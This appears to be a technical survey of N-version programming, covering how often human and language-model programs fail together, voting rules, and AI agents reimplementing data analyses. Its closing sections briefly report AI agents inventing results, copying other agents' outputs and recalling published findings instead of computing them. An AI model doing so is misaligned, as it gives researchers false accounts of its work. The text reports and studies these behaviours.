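Drawing two programs at random from a single pool worked less well than always pairing a human program with a model program. On 3n+1, random drawing gave an R of only 561 because many pairs consisted of two human programs. In some pools for 3n+1, the mixed pairs did better than independence predicts, which requires the negative covariance described by Littlewood and Miller.

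Almeida and colleagues attribute the advantage to different inputs being hard for people and for models. That explains the results before filtering, but not necessarily those after it. A program without the swap fails on three quarters of the 3n+1 inputs, so filtering removes it long before the mean failure rate reaches 1 in 10,000. Van der Meulen saw this in his own data, where missing swaps dominated at a mean failure rate of 5%, mistakes in the counting loop at 0.5%, and mistakes in the calculation at 0.05%. In one of the calculation mistakes, the program checks too late whether it has reached 1, so it gives the sequence from 1 a length of 4 instead of 1. The error shows on only three of his 2,500 inputs, because a longer sequence usually hides it.

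Part of the mixed pairs' advantage comes from how R is calculated, because pairs of two human programs or two model programs can include a program paired with itself, while mixed pairs cannot. Excluding these self-pairs would raise R from 3,345 to roughly 4,700 for two models on 3n+1, and from 212 to about 340 for two people on Factovisors. Mixed pairs would still have a higher R, but by a smaller margin.

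The same problem affects the comparison of languages. On 3n+1, at a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, Almeida and colleagues report an R of 44,378 for a C++ program paired with a Java program, both written by models, and 4,790 for two programs from the combined model pool. Only the combined pool includes self-pairs. Van der Meulen had noticed that splitting a pool for any reason makes pairs look more diverse, so he also split his programs at random into groups of the same sizes and counted only the gain beyond what the random split produced. Averaged over sixty tasks, pairing C with Pascal raised R by 13%, and pairing C with C++ raised it by 2%. In *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* (2012), Popov, Stankovic and Strigini likewise found that the gains from requiring differences between human programs varied by task and followed no simple rule. Almeida and colleagues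 follow that study's filtering method.

The most extreme ratio came from pairing people with open-weight models on 3n+1. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, R exceeded 2.9 million, 29 times what independence predicts. Almeida and colleagues call this value deceptive. They argue that the weak models failed often but on unrelated inputs, so the pair's reliability came almost entirely from the human program.

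A large R can arise when one program in a pair fails far more often than the other. If a model's program fails on half of all inputs, a human program fails on 1 in 10,000, and their failures are independent, the pair fails on 1 in 20,000. Measured against the model's program, R is 10,000, although adding that program to the human one only halves the failures. But the filtering should have given both pools the same failure rate, which rules out such an unequal pair. A simpler explanation is that almost no failures were left. The perfect programs alone form about 46 million mixed pairs, which makes 233 billion combinations of a pair and an input. An R of 2.9 million corresponds to about one joint failure among those combinations, and a second would have halved R.

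### Temperature

For the models that allowed it, Almeida and colleagues also compared programs written at the same temperature, without filtering out the less reliable ones. The resulting ratios are far smaller than those above, and closer to what a user would get from two unfiltered programs. The table gives R for two model programs at the highest temperature, 1.5, and for a model program paired with a human one. All the ratios fit a calculation based on the model's failure rate.

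| Task | Two model programs | One model, one human |
|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 3.51 | 2.34 |
| Factors and Factorials | about 1.15 | 8.20 |
| Factovisors | 4.73 | 15.20 |

On 3n+1 and Factovisors, R for two model programs rose with temperature and was highest at 1.5. However, fewer programs were usable at higher temperatures. On Factovisors, the number fell from 3,723 at 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5. On Factors and Factorials, temperature made almost no difference to R, as one would expect if most programs broke the same layout rule.

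The ratios for mixed pairs didn't change with temperature. Almeida and colleagues take this as evidence of a constant distance between human and model failures, but the difficulty of the inputs for people may alone explain it. On 3n+1, human programs failed on about 43% of the hard inputs. If the models' failures fall on those inputs at every temperature, a human program will repeat about 43% of them each time, giving a constant ratio of about 2.33 (1 / 0.43). A second model program at temperature 1.5 repeated only 28%, so it was a better check than a human program on this task.

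### Many people, many models

These results count against the broad claim that programs from language models are always less independent than programs by people. On 3n+1, at equal failure rates, model programs failed together less often than human programs did. Almeida and colleagues conclude that model failures are correlated, but tend to be less correlated than human failures. The evidence for this difference comes mainly from 3n+1, because the Factovisors results were mixed and formatting may have spoiled the Factors and Factorials results. All three are old contest tasks with solutions online, which the models may have learned.

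These results don't test the narrower claim about repeated samples from one model, because the pools mixed many models and Nogueira and colleagues found more shared failures within one model than between models. Calculating a separate ratio for each model, without self-pairs, would come much closer to testing it.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) suggests the opposite. It recorded how human and model solutions to the same problems performed on each test and measured how similar the records were. Human submissions varied much more and contained a wider range of errors, while solutions from the same model resembled each other most. However, the comparison did not control for failure rates, and records can look alike because both programs pass most of the tests. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, two programs that each fail a different test out of ten have a similarity of 0.89, although comparing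 their outputs would expose both failures.

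## Majority votes and the value of one more version

Taking a majority vote among three or more versions saves the user from investigating every mismatch, but if two of three versions make the same mistake, the vote will select the wrong answer.

### Four decision rules

A user with two versions can accept the output if both versions agree and stop if they differ. With three or more, the user can require all of them to agree, take the majority output, or take the most common output even if fewer than half of the versions produce it.

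Suppose that on one input each version has a 70% chance of being right. It has a 20% chance of making a common mistake that always produces the same wrong output, and a 10% chance of making an unusual mistake whose output no other version repeats. For versions drawn separately from one source, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Accepts a right output | Accepts a wrong output | Gives no result |
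|---|---|---|---|
| One version, no comparison | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Two versions, stop on a mismatch | 49.0% | 4.0% | 47.0% |
| Three versions, accept only if all agree | 34.3% | 0.8% | 64.9% |
| Three versions, take the majority | 78.4% | 10.4% | 11.2% |
| Three versions, take the commonest output, ties broken at random | 81.9% | 18.1% | 0% |

Requiring all three versions to agree accepts the fewest wrong outputs but withholds many right ones. At least one version is right 97% of the time, yet the rule accepts a right output only 34% of the time. The user can still recover the other right outputs by investigating. A majority vote accepts more than twice as many right outputs but also 13 times as many wrong ones, and the wrong ones all come from the common mistake. The last rule always gives an answer, which is only a guess when all three outputs differ.

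Stopping is only useful if the user can wait. An aircraft in flight can't, so Airbus also provides a backup. As Bishop describes the design, one computer monitors another that runs different software. If they disagree by more than a set margin, the pair shuts down and another pair takes over.

Bishop also warns against voting separately on values that depend on each other. Suppose three trains approach a junction that has room for two. One version stops train A, another stops train B and the third stops train C, and each choice is safe. If the versions vote on each signal separately, every train gets two votes to proceed, and all three enter the junction.

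### What a vote does on one input

Let θ be the difficulty of an input, the probability that a version fails on it. A vote among three versions fails if at least two of them fail, which has the probability

3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³ = 3θ² − 2θ³.

This counts a vote without a majority as a failure. If θ is 0.3, the vote fails with probability 0.216, so it does better than a single version. If θ is 0.7, the vote fails with probability 0.784, so it does worse. Adding versions strengthens both effects:

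| Versions voting | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.45 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.425 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.407 | 0.837 |
| 11 | 0.078 | 0.367 | 0.922 |
| 25 | 0.017 | 0.306 | 0.983 |

As the number of versions grows, the majority vote's failure rate approaches the share of inputs where θ is above one half, because a large vote almost always fails on those inputs and rarely on others. That share can be higher than the failure rate of a single version. Suppose θ is 0.6 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. One version fails on 6% of inputs, a vote among three on 6.5%, and a very large vote on 10%. Two versions both fail on only 3.6%, so a user who compares two versions and stops on every mismatch accepts fewer wrong results than a user who takes a majority vote among any number of versions.

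When the 1986 experiment was repeated with coding agents, 18 of 48 versions contained the circle mistake, so θ = 0.375 on the affected inputs. A vote among three versions therefore helped little, but a vote among 11 from the same population would fail on those inputs only about 19% of the time.

When an input has many possible wrong outputs, choosing the most common output has a different limit from a majority rule. In a large vote, it fails wherever some wrong output is more frequent than the right one. Suppose 40% of versions are right and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong outputs. No output has a majority, but with enough versions the right one will be the most common. If 45% of versions instead give the same wrong output, that output will win. For yes-or-no outputs, the two limits are the same.

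Adding a version can also be useless under the strictest rule. Suppose every version gives the same wrong output on 5% of inputs. On the rest, each version fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, and no two give the same wrong output. Two versions match on 82% of inputs, and 6.1% of those matches are wrong. Three versions all match on only 74%, and 6.7% of those matches are wrong. Two versions already disagree whenever either makes an error the other doesn't share, so the third only adds disagreements on inputs where the first two were right. A version from a source that doesn't share the common mistake would be much more useful.

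### Voting over programs from language models

Language model researchers call the rule of choosing the most common output self-consistency. Wang and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for reasoning problems such as mathematics. The model answers the same question several times, starting from scratch each time, and the user takes the most frequent final answer. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Majority Voting for Code Generation* that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers.

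Taking a majority vote among programs requires running them, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, sampled up to a million programs and grouped them by their outputs on example tests. MBR-Exec, from the same year, scores each program by how often its outputs match those of the others. CodeT also has the model write tests with expected outputs, and ranks programs by how well they agree with the tests and with each other.

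Launer and colleagues measured how much such a vote recovers. A small Qwen model wrote 64 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench. A program got a point each time its output on an input matched another program's, and the vote selected the program with the most points. The researchers used the benchmark's own test inputs, so poor inputs can't explain the remaining errors.

| Result for 64 programs per problem | Share of problems |
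|---|---|
| Average program is right | 30.8% |
| Program chosen by the vote is right | 41.2% |
| At least one program is right | 48.9% |

The vote closed a little over half of the gap between an average program and a perfect choice. It had already passed 40% with 32 programs, so the second 32 added only about one percentage point. Taking more samples makes it more likely that at least one is right, but it doesn't raise the expected share that are right. If θ is 0.9, 64 samples will almost certainly include a right program, but a majority vote will almost certainly reject it.

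Launer and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce the outputs that won the vote. The share of its programs that were correct rose from 30.8% to 36.9%, but the share of problems with at least one correct program fell from 48.9% to 45.0%, a drop within the margin of error. The model did not learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before, which they attribute to the training rewarding agreement on wrong solutions.

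Stronger models make fewer errors for a vote to correct. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) tested three Gemini models on stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP, the two benchmarks of short Python tasks. Each model ran at three levels of reasoning effort, giving 18 combinations of model, effort and benchmark. For each task they sampled 50 programs, ran them on 50 inputs written by the model, and grouped programs that gave identical outputs or errors on every input. They returned the shortest program from the largest group, preferring groups whose programs ran without errors.

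Their headline result is a gain of 19–52 percentage points over majority voting. But the majority rule in that comparison discarded every program that crashed on any generated input. Some generated inputs violated the specification, and a correct program may crash on those. The rule therefore discarded many correct programs and did worse than taking the first valid one.

Voting gained very little over taking the first valid program. On the MBPP tasks, choosing from the largest group did better in two of the nine combinations, equally well in two and worse in five, and the difference was always less than two percentage points. Voting could change little because the largest group typically held 38–48 of the 50 programs.

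Jiang and colleagues found 119 cases, across 52 tasks, in which their method failed to choose a correct program that the model had written. In 88 of these, the model's temperature-zero program was correct, so raising the temperature had apparently made a wrong answer more common than the correct one. In the failed cases, the largest group held about 26 of the 50 programs on average. A narrow lead is therefore a reason to look more closely, but a user who sees only the winning program can't do that.

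The choice of inputs mattered more than the choice among three ways of counting agreement. In one comparison using the same programs, accuracy was 86.6% when Jiang and colleagues used only the examples from the task description, and 97.2% when the model first listed kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list with duplicates, and then wrote several of each. In a separate test of the number of inputs, accuracy rose from 95.1% with five to 97.0% with 30, and stayed there with 50.

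More samples can keep helping if the final choice depends on something other than popularity. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a system that wrote thousands of programs for each part of a problem from the International Olympiad in Informatics. It grouped the programs by behaviour, then had a model judge the groups in a tournament. The score kept rising with the number of programs. A model judge can pick a correct program from a small group, but it may make mistakes similar to those in the programs it judges.

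### Several ordinary versions or one better one

Money spent on three versions could instead pay for more careful work on one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) examine this choice in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, named after an article by Hatton (1997). Hatton argued that three versions of ordinary quality, combined by a majority vote, can be more reliable than one excellent version at the same cost. He also expected the advantage to grow as the required reliability rises.

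If a vote reduces failures by a factor of 19, one version has to become 19 times more reliable for the same money before it is the better buy. Hatton's second claim requires that factor to increase as the individual versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues checked this by removing the worst versions from the Knight and Leveson data, one at a time, to imitate better programming:

| Worst versions removed | Failures per million inputs, one version | Failures per million inputs, majority of three | Ratio |
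|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| 8 | 83 | 4.7 | 18 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |

The ratio first falls and then rises, which broadly supports Hatton. But the figure of 92 is very uncertain, because it implies only four inputs on which two of the remaining 12 versions failed together.

The data from NASA's 20 navigation programs show the opposite trend. The researchers ran the programs under six conditions, with different numbers of broken sensors. Where a single version failed least, on 38 inputs per million, a vote only halved the failures. Under a condition where a single version failed on 6,387 per million, the vote reduced failures by a factor of 64. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and the NASA comparison changes the inputs rather than the quality of the programming. They conclude that the trend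 can go in either direction and that nobody can tell beforehand which, so Hatton's rule can't be relied on.

Lui Sha reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hatton's. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha compared spending a limited budget on one version with dividing it among three, and almost always preferred one. Voting does improve reliability, according to the post, but too little to be worth the cost when other protections are available.

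Bishop treats the choice as a gamble in which each version has probability p of containing no faults, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of three versions are faultless is then p²(3 − 2p). He also considers a pair of versions that stops whenever the two disagree. This pair is unsafe only if both versions are faulty.

| Chance that one version is faultless | Risk with one version | Risk with a majority of three | Risk with a pair that stops |
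|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Majority voting works best when the versions are already good: it gains nothing if each has a 50% chance of being correct, but a great deal at 99%. If it is safe to stop when versions disagree, using two versions takes less work than voting among three and carries at most half the risk of a wrong result. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that any two faulty versions fail together, but optimistic because it assumes that faults in one version don't make faults in another more likely.

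With language models, a third version costs little, which changes the budget argument. The realistic alternatives are a stronger model, more inputs, or some of a person's time. Nogueira and colleagues found that no combination of models beat the best single model by majority vote, and that groups of three achieved only 43% of the gain expected if their errors were independent. Running more inputs takes even less time than generating another version. Jiang and colleagues needed 90–700 seconds of model time per task, but only 10–30 seconds to run 50 programs on 50 inputs each.

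The same effort could instead go into writing checks inside one program, for example that a count never exceeds the number of rows. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha and colleagues had 24 programmers add such checks to existing Launch Interceptor programs. Self-checks and voting caught different errors. The self-checks revealed faults that a vote among 28 versions on a million inputs had missed, because they could examine internal values that never reached the output. They also raised many false alarms, and some programmers wrote far better checks than others.

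### Why testing can't confirm independence at very low failure rates

Designers of critical systems hoped to combine three fairly reliable versions by majority vote and calculate that the result would almost never fail. Butler and Finelli (1991) show in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* why no experiment can justify that calculation.

Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together with a probability of about

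3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

A system that processes one input per second would then have about a one in 100 million chance of failing within an hour. If the failures are not independent, the same failure rates allow a chance anywhere from zero to about 1%. Nearly all of the claimed reliability therefore comes from assuming independence.

Testing the assumption means measuring how often the versions fail together. Any two versions failing together defeats the vote, so these joint failures have to be at least as rare as the system failures that the designers want to rule out. Measuring their rate directly therefore takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli calculate that one copy of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the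 average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

A long test without joint failures does not prove that versions fail independently. In one example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably record no joint failure, but someone who therefore assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

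Experiments can therefore refute independence, as Knight and Leveson did, but can't confirm it at failure rates this low. Most calculations don't need such reliability. A researcher who would tolerate errors on one table in a thousand can test for disagreements at that rate with about 3,000 random inputs. But anyone who multiplies the error rates of two models and reports a one-in-a-billion chance that both are wrong faces the same limit.

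### After a mismatch

A mismatch is most useful when the user finds its cause instead of settling it by a vote. The search can go in this order:

1. Save both programs, both outputs and the input. Check that the specification allows the input, and that the difference is more than rounding or the order of a list.
2. Shrink the input. Cut the table in half and keep a half on which the versions still differ. If a single row among two million causes the difference, 21 cuts will isolate it. If the versions agree on each half separately, the cause involves rows from both, such as a duplicate.
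3. Compare the intermediate values from the beginning and find the first one that differs. Starting in the middle is quicker but can mislead, because error masking may make the values agree again after an earlier difference.
4. Read the part of the specification that covers this step, and work out the right value by hand before checking which version gave it.
5. Decide whether one program is wrong, both are wrong, or the specification allows both answers.

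In the reaction-time example, the instructions give no reason to drop participant C, so the program that did so is wrong. If C's reaction time had been missing instead of their schooling, the instructions wouldn't have specified what to do. The researcher would then have to add a rule, even if two of three versions had handled the missing value the same way.

The older or more trusted version can be wrong. When researchers retested the reactor-protection programs, they compared them with finished programs from the original project that they had considered perfect. Bishop reports that the comparison revealed that those finished programs shared a fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test. Another discrepancy may not have been a fault, because the program had followed a reasonable reading of the specification.

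If the specification is at fault, its author should correct it and check that every writer acts on the correction. Of the 93 faults in a flight-control project that used six programming languages, Bishop counts only two shared faults that came from the specification. One came from illegible text and the other from a failure to respond to a change in the specification.

If a program is wrong, its writer needs the relevant part of the specification, the input, and the value worked out by hand. The writer still shouldn't see the other program or its output, because a repair copied from them could introduce mistakes that haven't yet caused a disagreement. Asking two agents to discuss their outputs until they agree carries the same risk, because one may simply accept the other's answer.

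After a repair, a match on the input that exposed the fault is weak evidence, because the writer already knew the correct answer for that input, so the versions need to run again on new inputs. Each round of repairs removes faults that make the versions disagree but leaves the ones they share. Once two versions agree on everything the user tries, further runs on similar inputs will find little, and a new version from a different source has a better chance of exposing the remaining faults.

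## Reimplementing data analyses and scientific calculations

A data analysis usually starts from a looser request than a programming-contest problem, which normally has one right output for each input. If a researcher asks whether schooling affects reaction time, the analyst has to decide which participants to exclude, which other variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, and two competent analysts may decide differently. A mismatch between their results can therefore come from two defensible methods rather than an error in either program. There is also usually only one dataset and one main answer to compare.

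### Nine packages for one seismic calculation

Oil companies search for oil by recording echoes from layers of rock and processing the recordings into an image. Several firms wrote large software packages to do this, keeping their code secret from rivals but following much of the same published mathematics. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts reported a comparison of these packages in 1994, which they believed was the largest N-version experiment up to then.

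Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, describes how nine packages processed the same recordings through a chain of 14 published algorithms, each working on the output of the one before. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the value of every setting that a user could choose. Hatton and Roberts compared the packages' data after each step:

| Point in the chain | Approximate spread between packages |
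|---|---|
| After reading the tape | 0.001% |
| Fourth comparison | 8% |
| Sixth to tenth comparisons | 30–100% |
| After a step that compresses the data | 20% |
| Final data, which geologists interpret | 100% |

The packages agreed to six significant figures at the start but only about one at the end. Geologists relied on two or three figures for some of their conclusions. Comparing the packages only after the compression step would have missed much of the earlier disagreement.

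Hatton attributes the spread to software faults. Differences between computers and compilers can't explain it, because a single package gave results that agreed to four figures when run on several machines. Some outputs were also shifted by one or two positions in time, which is typical of a counting error, and Hatton removed these shifts before measuring the spread. When he and Roberts reported several obvious discrepancies to the developers, the developers found a fault every time, and correcting it made the discrepancy disappear. This doesn't prove that faults caused the other discrepancies, some of which may come from choices that a published formula leaves open, such as how to treat the edges of the data.

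The experiment also suggests how much a tight specification reduces disagreement. The companies had their own variants of another 20 processes, and the packages disagreed two to seven times as much on those as on the published algorithms. Some of this gap may arise because the company variants were harder to program.

The disagreements were not random. Wilson (2021), in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, takes this to mean that developers of different packages made similar mistakes. Hatton reports only that the results fell into distinct groups and that different packages were furthest from the others at different steps. Packages could form a group because they shared a fault or a legitimate method.

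Wilson also describes a 2019 comparison of five programs that turn sonar echoes into maps of the seabed. Their maps often differed by more than 5 decibels, a factor of about three in intensity, even when made from the same data. The developers supplied intermediate results, which already differed widely just after the programs had read the raw data. Some differences came from different scientific assumptions and others from different ways of doing the calculation.

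### Double programming in clinical trials

Statisticians who analyse drug trials routinely use reimplementation, which they call double programming. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes independent programming as essential quality control for the tables, figures and listings that report a trial. The second programmer usually receives the trial data, the statistical analysis plan and the layout of the required tables, but not the first program. A comparison program then checks the two sets of results value by value, and the programmers find the cause of each difference.

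The analysis plan specifies many of the choices that a looser request leaves open, so a mismatch is more likely to reveal a fault or a gap in the plan. Comparing each table with its second version can still miss contradictions between tables, such as one table counting 212 patients and another 210 when both should cover the same group. Lu and colleagues note that checks across tables still depend heavily on human reviewers. Their tool can use a language model to interpret the tables' wording, but ordinary programs do the arithmetic because Lu and colleagues don't consider language models a reliable substitute for programmed checks.

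Published counts of the errors that double programming catches are hard to find, though drug companies and regulators may have their own. Published counts are also hard to find for double programming in which a language model replaces the second programmer.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 research teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team tested nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions and answered yes or no to each. The organisers asked the teams to use their usual methods, and no two teams used the same sequence of steps.

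On average across the hypotheses, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority. The published rates imply that two teams picked at random would give the same answer about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if teams answered by coin toss. Agreement was highest on three hypotheses, for each of which only 5.7% of teams answered yes. For another hypothesis, 84.3% answered yes, and for the other five, between 21% and 37% did.

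A majority vote would have discarded useful information. When the organisers statistically combined the teams' brain maps, they found evidence for four hypotheses, but most teams had answered yes to only one of them. A team turns its map into a yes or no by applying a threshold, and many maps can show an effect in the same direction even if most of them don't pass the threshold.

Some of the variation did not come from defensible choices. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that were reversed relative to the main group's. Four used a statistical model that failed to separate the brain's response to a possible gain from its general activity during the task. Two others included overlapping variables that changed the meaning of the main result, and the organisers lacked details for the seventh. On the first hypothesis, most teams with reversed maps answered no, as did most teams with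 ordinary maps, so comparing only the answers would have hidden the problem.

### Separating a choice from a fault

Suppose the reaction-time study has grown to 104 adults. Fifty have 10 years of schooling and average 480 ms, and another fifty have 14 years and average 440 ms. Schooling is missing for the remaining four, who average 520 ms. The data file marks missing values as 99, a convention described in its notes.

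The instructions ask for a regression of reaction time on standardised years of schooling, leaving out anyone whose schooling is missing. Standardising here means measuring schooling in standard deviations, so the coefficient is the change in reaction time that goes with one standard deviation more schooling. Three versions give three answers:

| Version | Coefficient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First | −20.0 ms | Divides by n in the standard deviation, the default in Python's NumPy |
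| Second | −20.1 ms | Divides by n − 1, the default in R |
| Third | +9.2 ms | Treats 99 as a real number of years |

Among the 100 people with known schooling, each extra year of schooling is associated with a 10 ms shorter reaction time. The standard deviation is 2 years if the program divides by n and 2.01 if it divides by n − 1, so the first two versions differ in the third digit. The third version includes four people with slow reaction times who appear to have 99 years of schooling, which reverses the slope.

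The researcher adds "divide by n" to the instructions and sends the change to all three writers. The first two versions then match at −20.0, which shows that the default setting caused their mismatch. The third still prints +9.2. The instructions now specify the method, so this mismatch suggests a fault, and the row counts (100, 100 and 104) help to locate it.

The cause of a mismatch is hard to infer from its size. Suppose a fourth version divides by n but accidentally drops one person with 10 years of schooling and a reaction time of 490 ms. It would print −19.9, which is as close to the first result as the second version's −20.1. A tolerance wide enough to accept a different default would therefore also hide the lost row. A change of sign doesn't prove that a program is faulty either, because it can come from a legitimate difference in what the analysts measured.

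When two versions differ in several choices, the researcher can change one choice at a time in the first program until it follows the same method as the second. If the outputs then match, those choices explain the original mismatch. Otherwise, someone needs to look for a fault. Where both methods are defensible, the researcher should report both results, because choosing one after seeing the numbers would let them pick the answer they prefer.

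### People redoing an AI system's analyses

Kosmos, an AI research system from Edison Scientific, works on a dataset and a research objective for up to 12 hours. It runs an average of 42,000 lines of code, far more than most users would review, and summarises its findings in reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three of these reports and asked expert scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers behind them. The scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

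| Type of statement | Supported |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

The percentages imply that the scientists reproduced 47 of 55 data-analysis statements. If the 55 statements were independent, a sample of this size would be compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 92%. Statements from the same report may depend on the same steps, which would make the rate less certain.

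The eight failures may include mistakes by the scientists and differences between defensible methods. The successes are weaker evidence than matching numbers would be, because two analyses can agree that a substance's level rises but disagree about how much. The evaluation also comes from the system's developers, who chose the three reports as representative.

In another test, Kosmos received a research objective and unpublished measurements of chemicals in mouse brains, which a human team had already analysed. Its estimates of how much the top 15 substances had changed were almost identical to the human team's, with an R² of 0.998. But only nine of its top 15 substances matched those in the original analysis.

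### AI agents as second analysts

AI agents can also redo human analyses. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents tried to reproduce published social-science results without the original code. For the strongest models, more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors they produced matched the published values exactly after rounding to the number of digits in the paper. A notable share of the coefficients differed substantially from the originals. Descriptive statistics, such as averages, were easier to reproduce than the main results, perhaps because they involve fewer choices.

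A mismatch here can come from an error on either side or from a detail that the paper left out, so the match rate depends on both the paper and the agent. A user could fill in the missing details and run the agent again, as in the schooling example, to see which mismatches remain.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, but chose its own data cleaning and statistical model. A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and rejected a third of the runs, for example because the agent had invented results or estimated the wrong quantity. It still rejected 23% of the runs with neutral instructions.

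The accepted analyses also disagreed, even on the sign of the effect in a study of television news and political views. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) likewise found that two agents could reach different conclusions from the same data, though it tested only one task and gave the models no chance to revise their code.

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts and had the lowest rejection rate, 18%. Its work may have been better, but a model may also overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

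Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the written method of one human team from a study of football referees. The agents could depart from the method if they thought it necessary, but their estimates clustered around the team's original result. Details the method left open did not change the conclusion. This is encouraging evidence for writing choices down, although it covers only one team's method.

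Bertran and colleagues also varied how the prompt presented the hypothesis. The share of agents that found support for it was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt openly encouraged a search for favourable results than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible made much less difference. Two agents given the same leading prompt may therefore agree because of the prompt rather than the data.

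### When agents make the same choice

Agents can also agree because they all choose the same method, which hides that another method would change the result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The agents worked in isolation because some had found and copied each other's outputs in trial runs without it.

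One question was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be correct because share prices rose. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points across all agents, but at most 0.25 points among agents that used the same measure. Specifying the measure would therefore have removed nearly all of the disagreement.

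When Gao and Xiao repeated the test with 35 OpenAI Codex agents, 34 counted shares. If a user picked two of these agents at random, both would count shares 94% of the time. Their results would probably be close, and the user would learn that volume had fallen but not that its dollar value had risen. Only 40% of the Claude agents counted shares, so using a Claude agent for the second analysis would have been more likely to reveal the choice of measure.

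Using a different model from the same company can also help. To measure how efficiently the market set prices, all 50 Claude Opus agents chose the variance ratio, while 87% of the 100 Claude Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation. Comparing an Opus agent's work with a Sonnet agent's would therefore usually have revealed the choice of method, which comparing two Opus agents never would.

Sometimes neither model used the alternative method. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line to the data, but 58% of human teams in the earlier study that Gao and Xiao followed had calculated relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged trend lines by asking for an average change per year. If so, two agents given the same instructions would agree partly because of the wording.

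Showing agents each other's work doesn't solve the problem. Written reviews by other agents left the range of estimates almost unchanged. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, estimates that used the same type of measure moved much closer together, but Gao and Xiao attribute this mainly to imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

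*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared agents with people on the football data, which were used to test whether players with darker skin received more red cards. Of the 29 human reports, 76% concluded that they did, compared with 86% of the agents' analyses. Two human reports picked at random would agree about 62% of the time, and two agent analyses about 76%. The agents' conclusions formed two tight clusters, while the human ones were more evenly spread. Although the agents agreed more often, nothing in the comparison shows that they were more often right.

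Some agents may agree without analysing the data. In early runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents recalled the football study's published findings from their training data instead of calculating a result. Two such agents could match each other and the original paper without providing new evidence. A user can reduce this risk by choosing unpublished data, or by checking that each program's output contains the reported numbers.

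A user can vary the choices in an analysis deliberately instead of relying on agents to disagree. One agent lists the possible choices, another rejects the invalid ones, and the user runs the analysis with many combinations of the rest. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published studies, producing 1,755 estimates. The effect usually kept its published direction but often lost statistical significance. In one study, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. The papers mostly didn't mention the choices that affected the results most.

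These estimates need checking too, because a faulty program can make a sound conclusion look fragile. An agent that reviewed the code found five faults serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems. One program contained an invalid procedure labelled as a randomisation test, which would have produced plausible numbers.

A list of choices can also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from analyses by Bertran and colleagues fell outside their fixed list of categories, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. Asking several models to add to the list may help, but a specialist should also look for common methods that none of the models proposed. In the trading study, these included the method most human teams had used.
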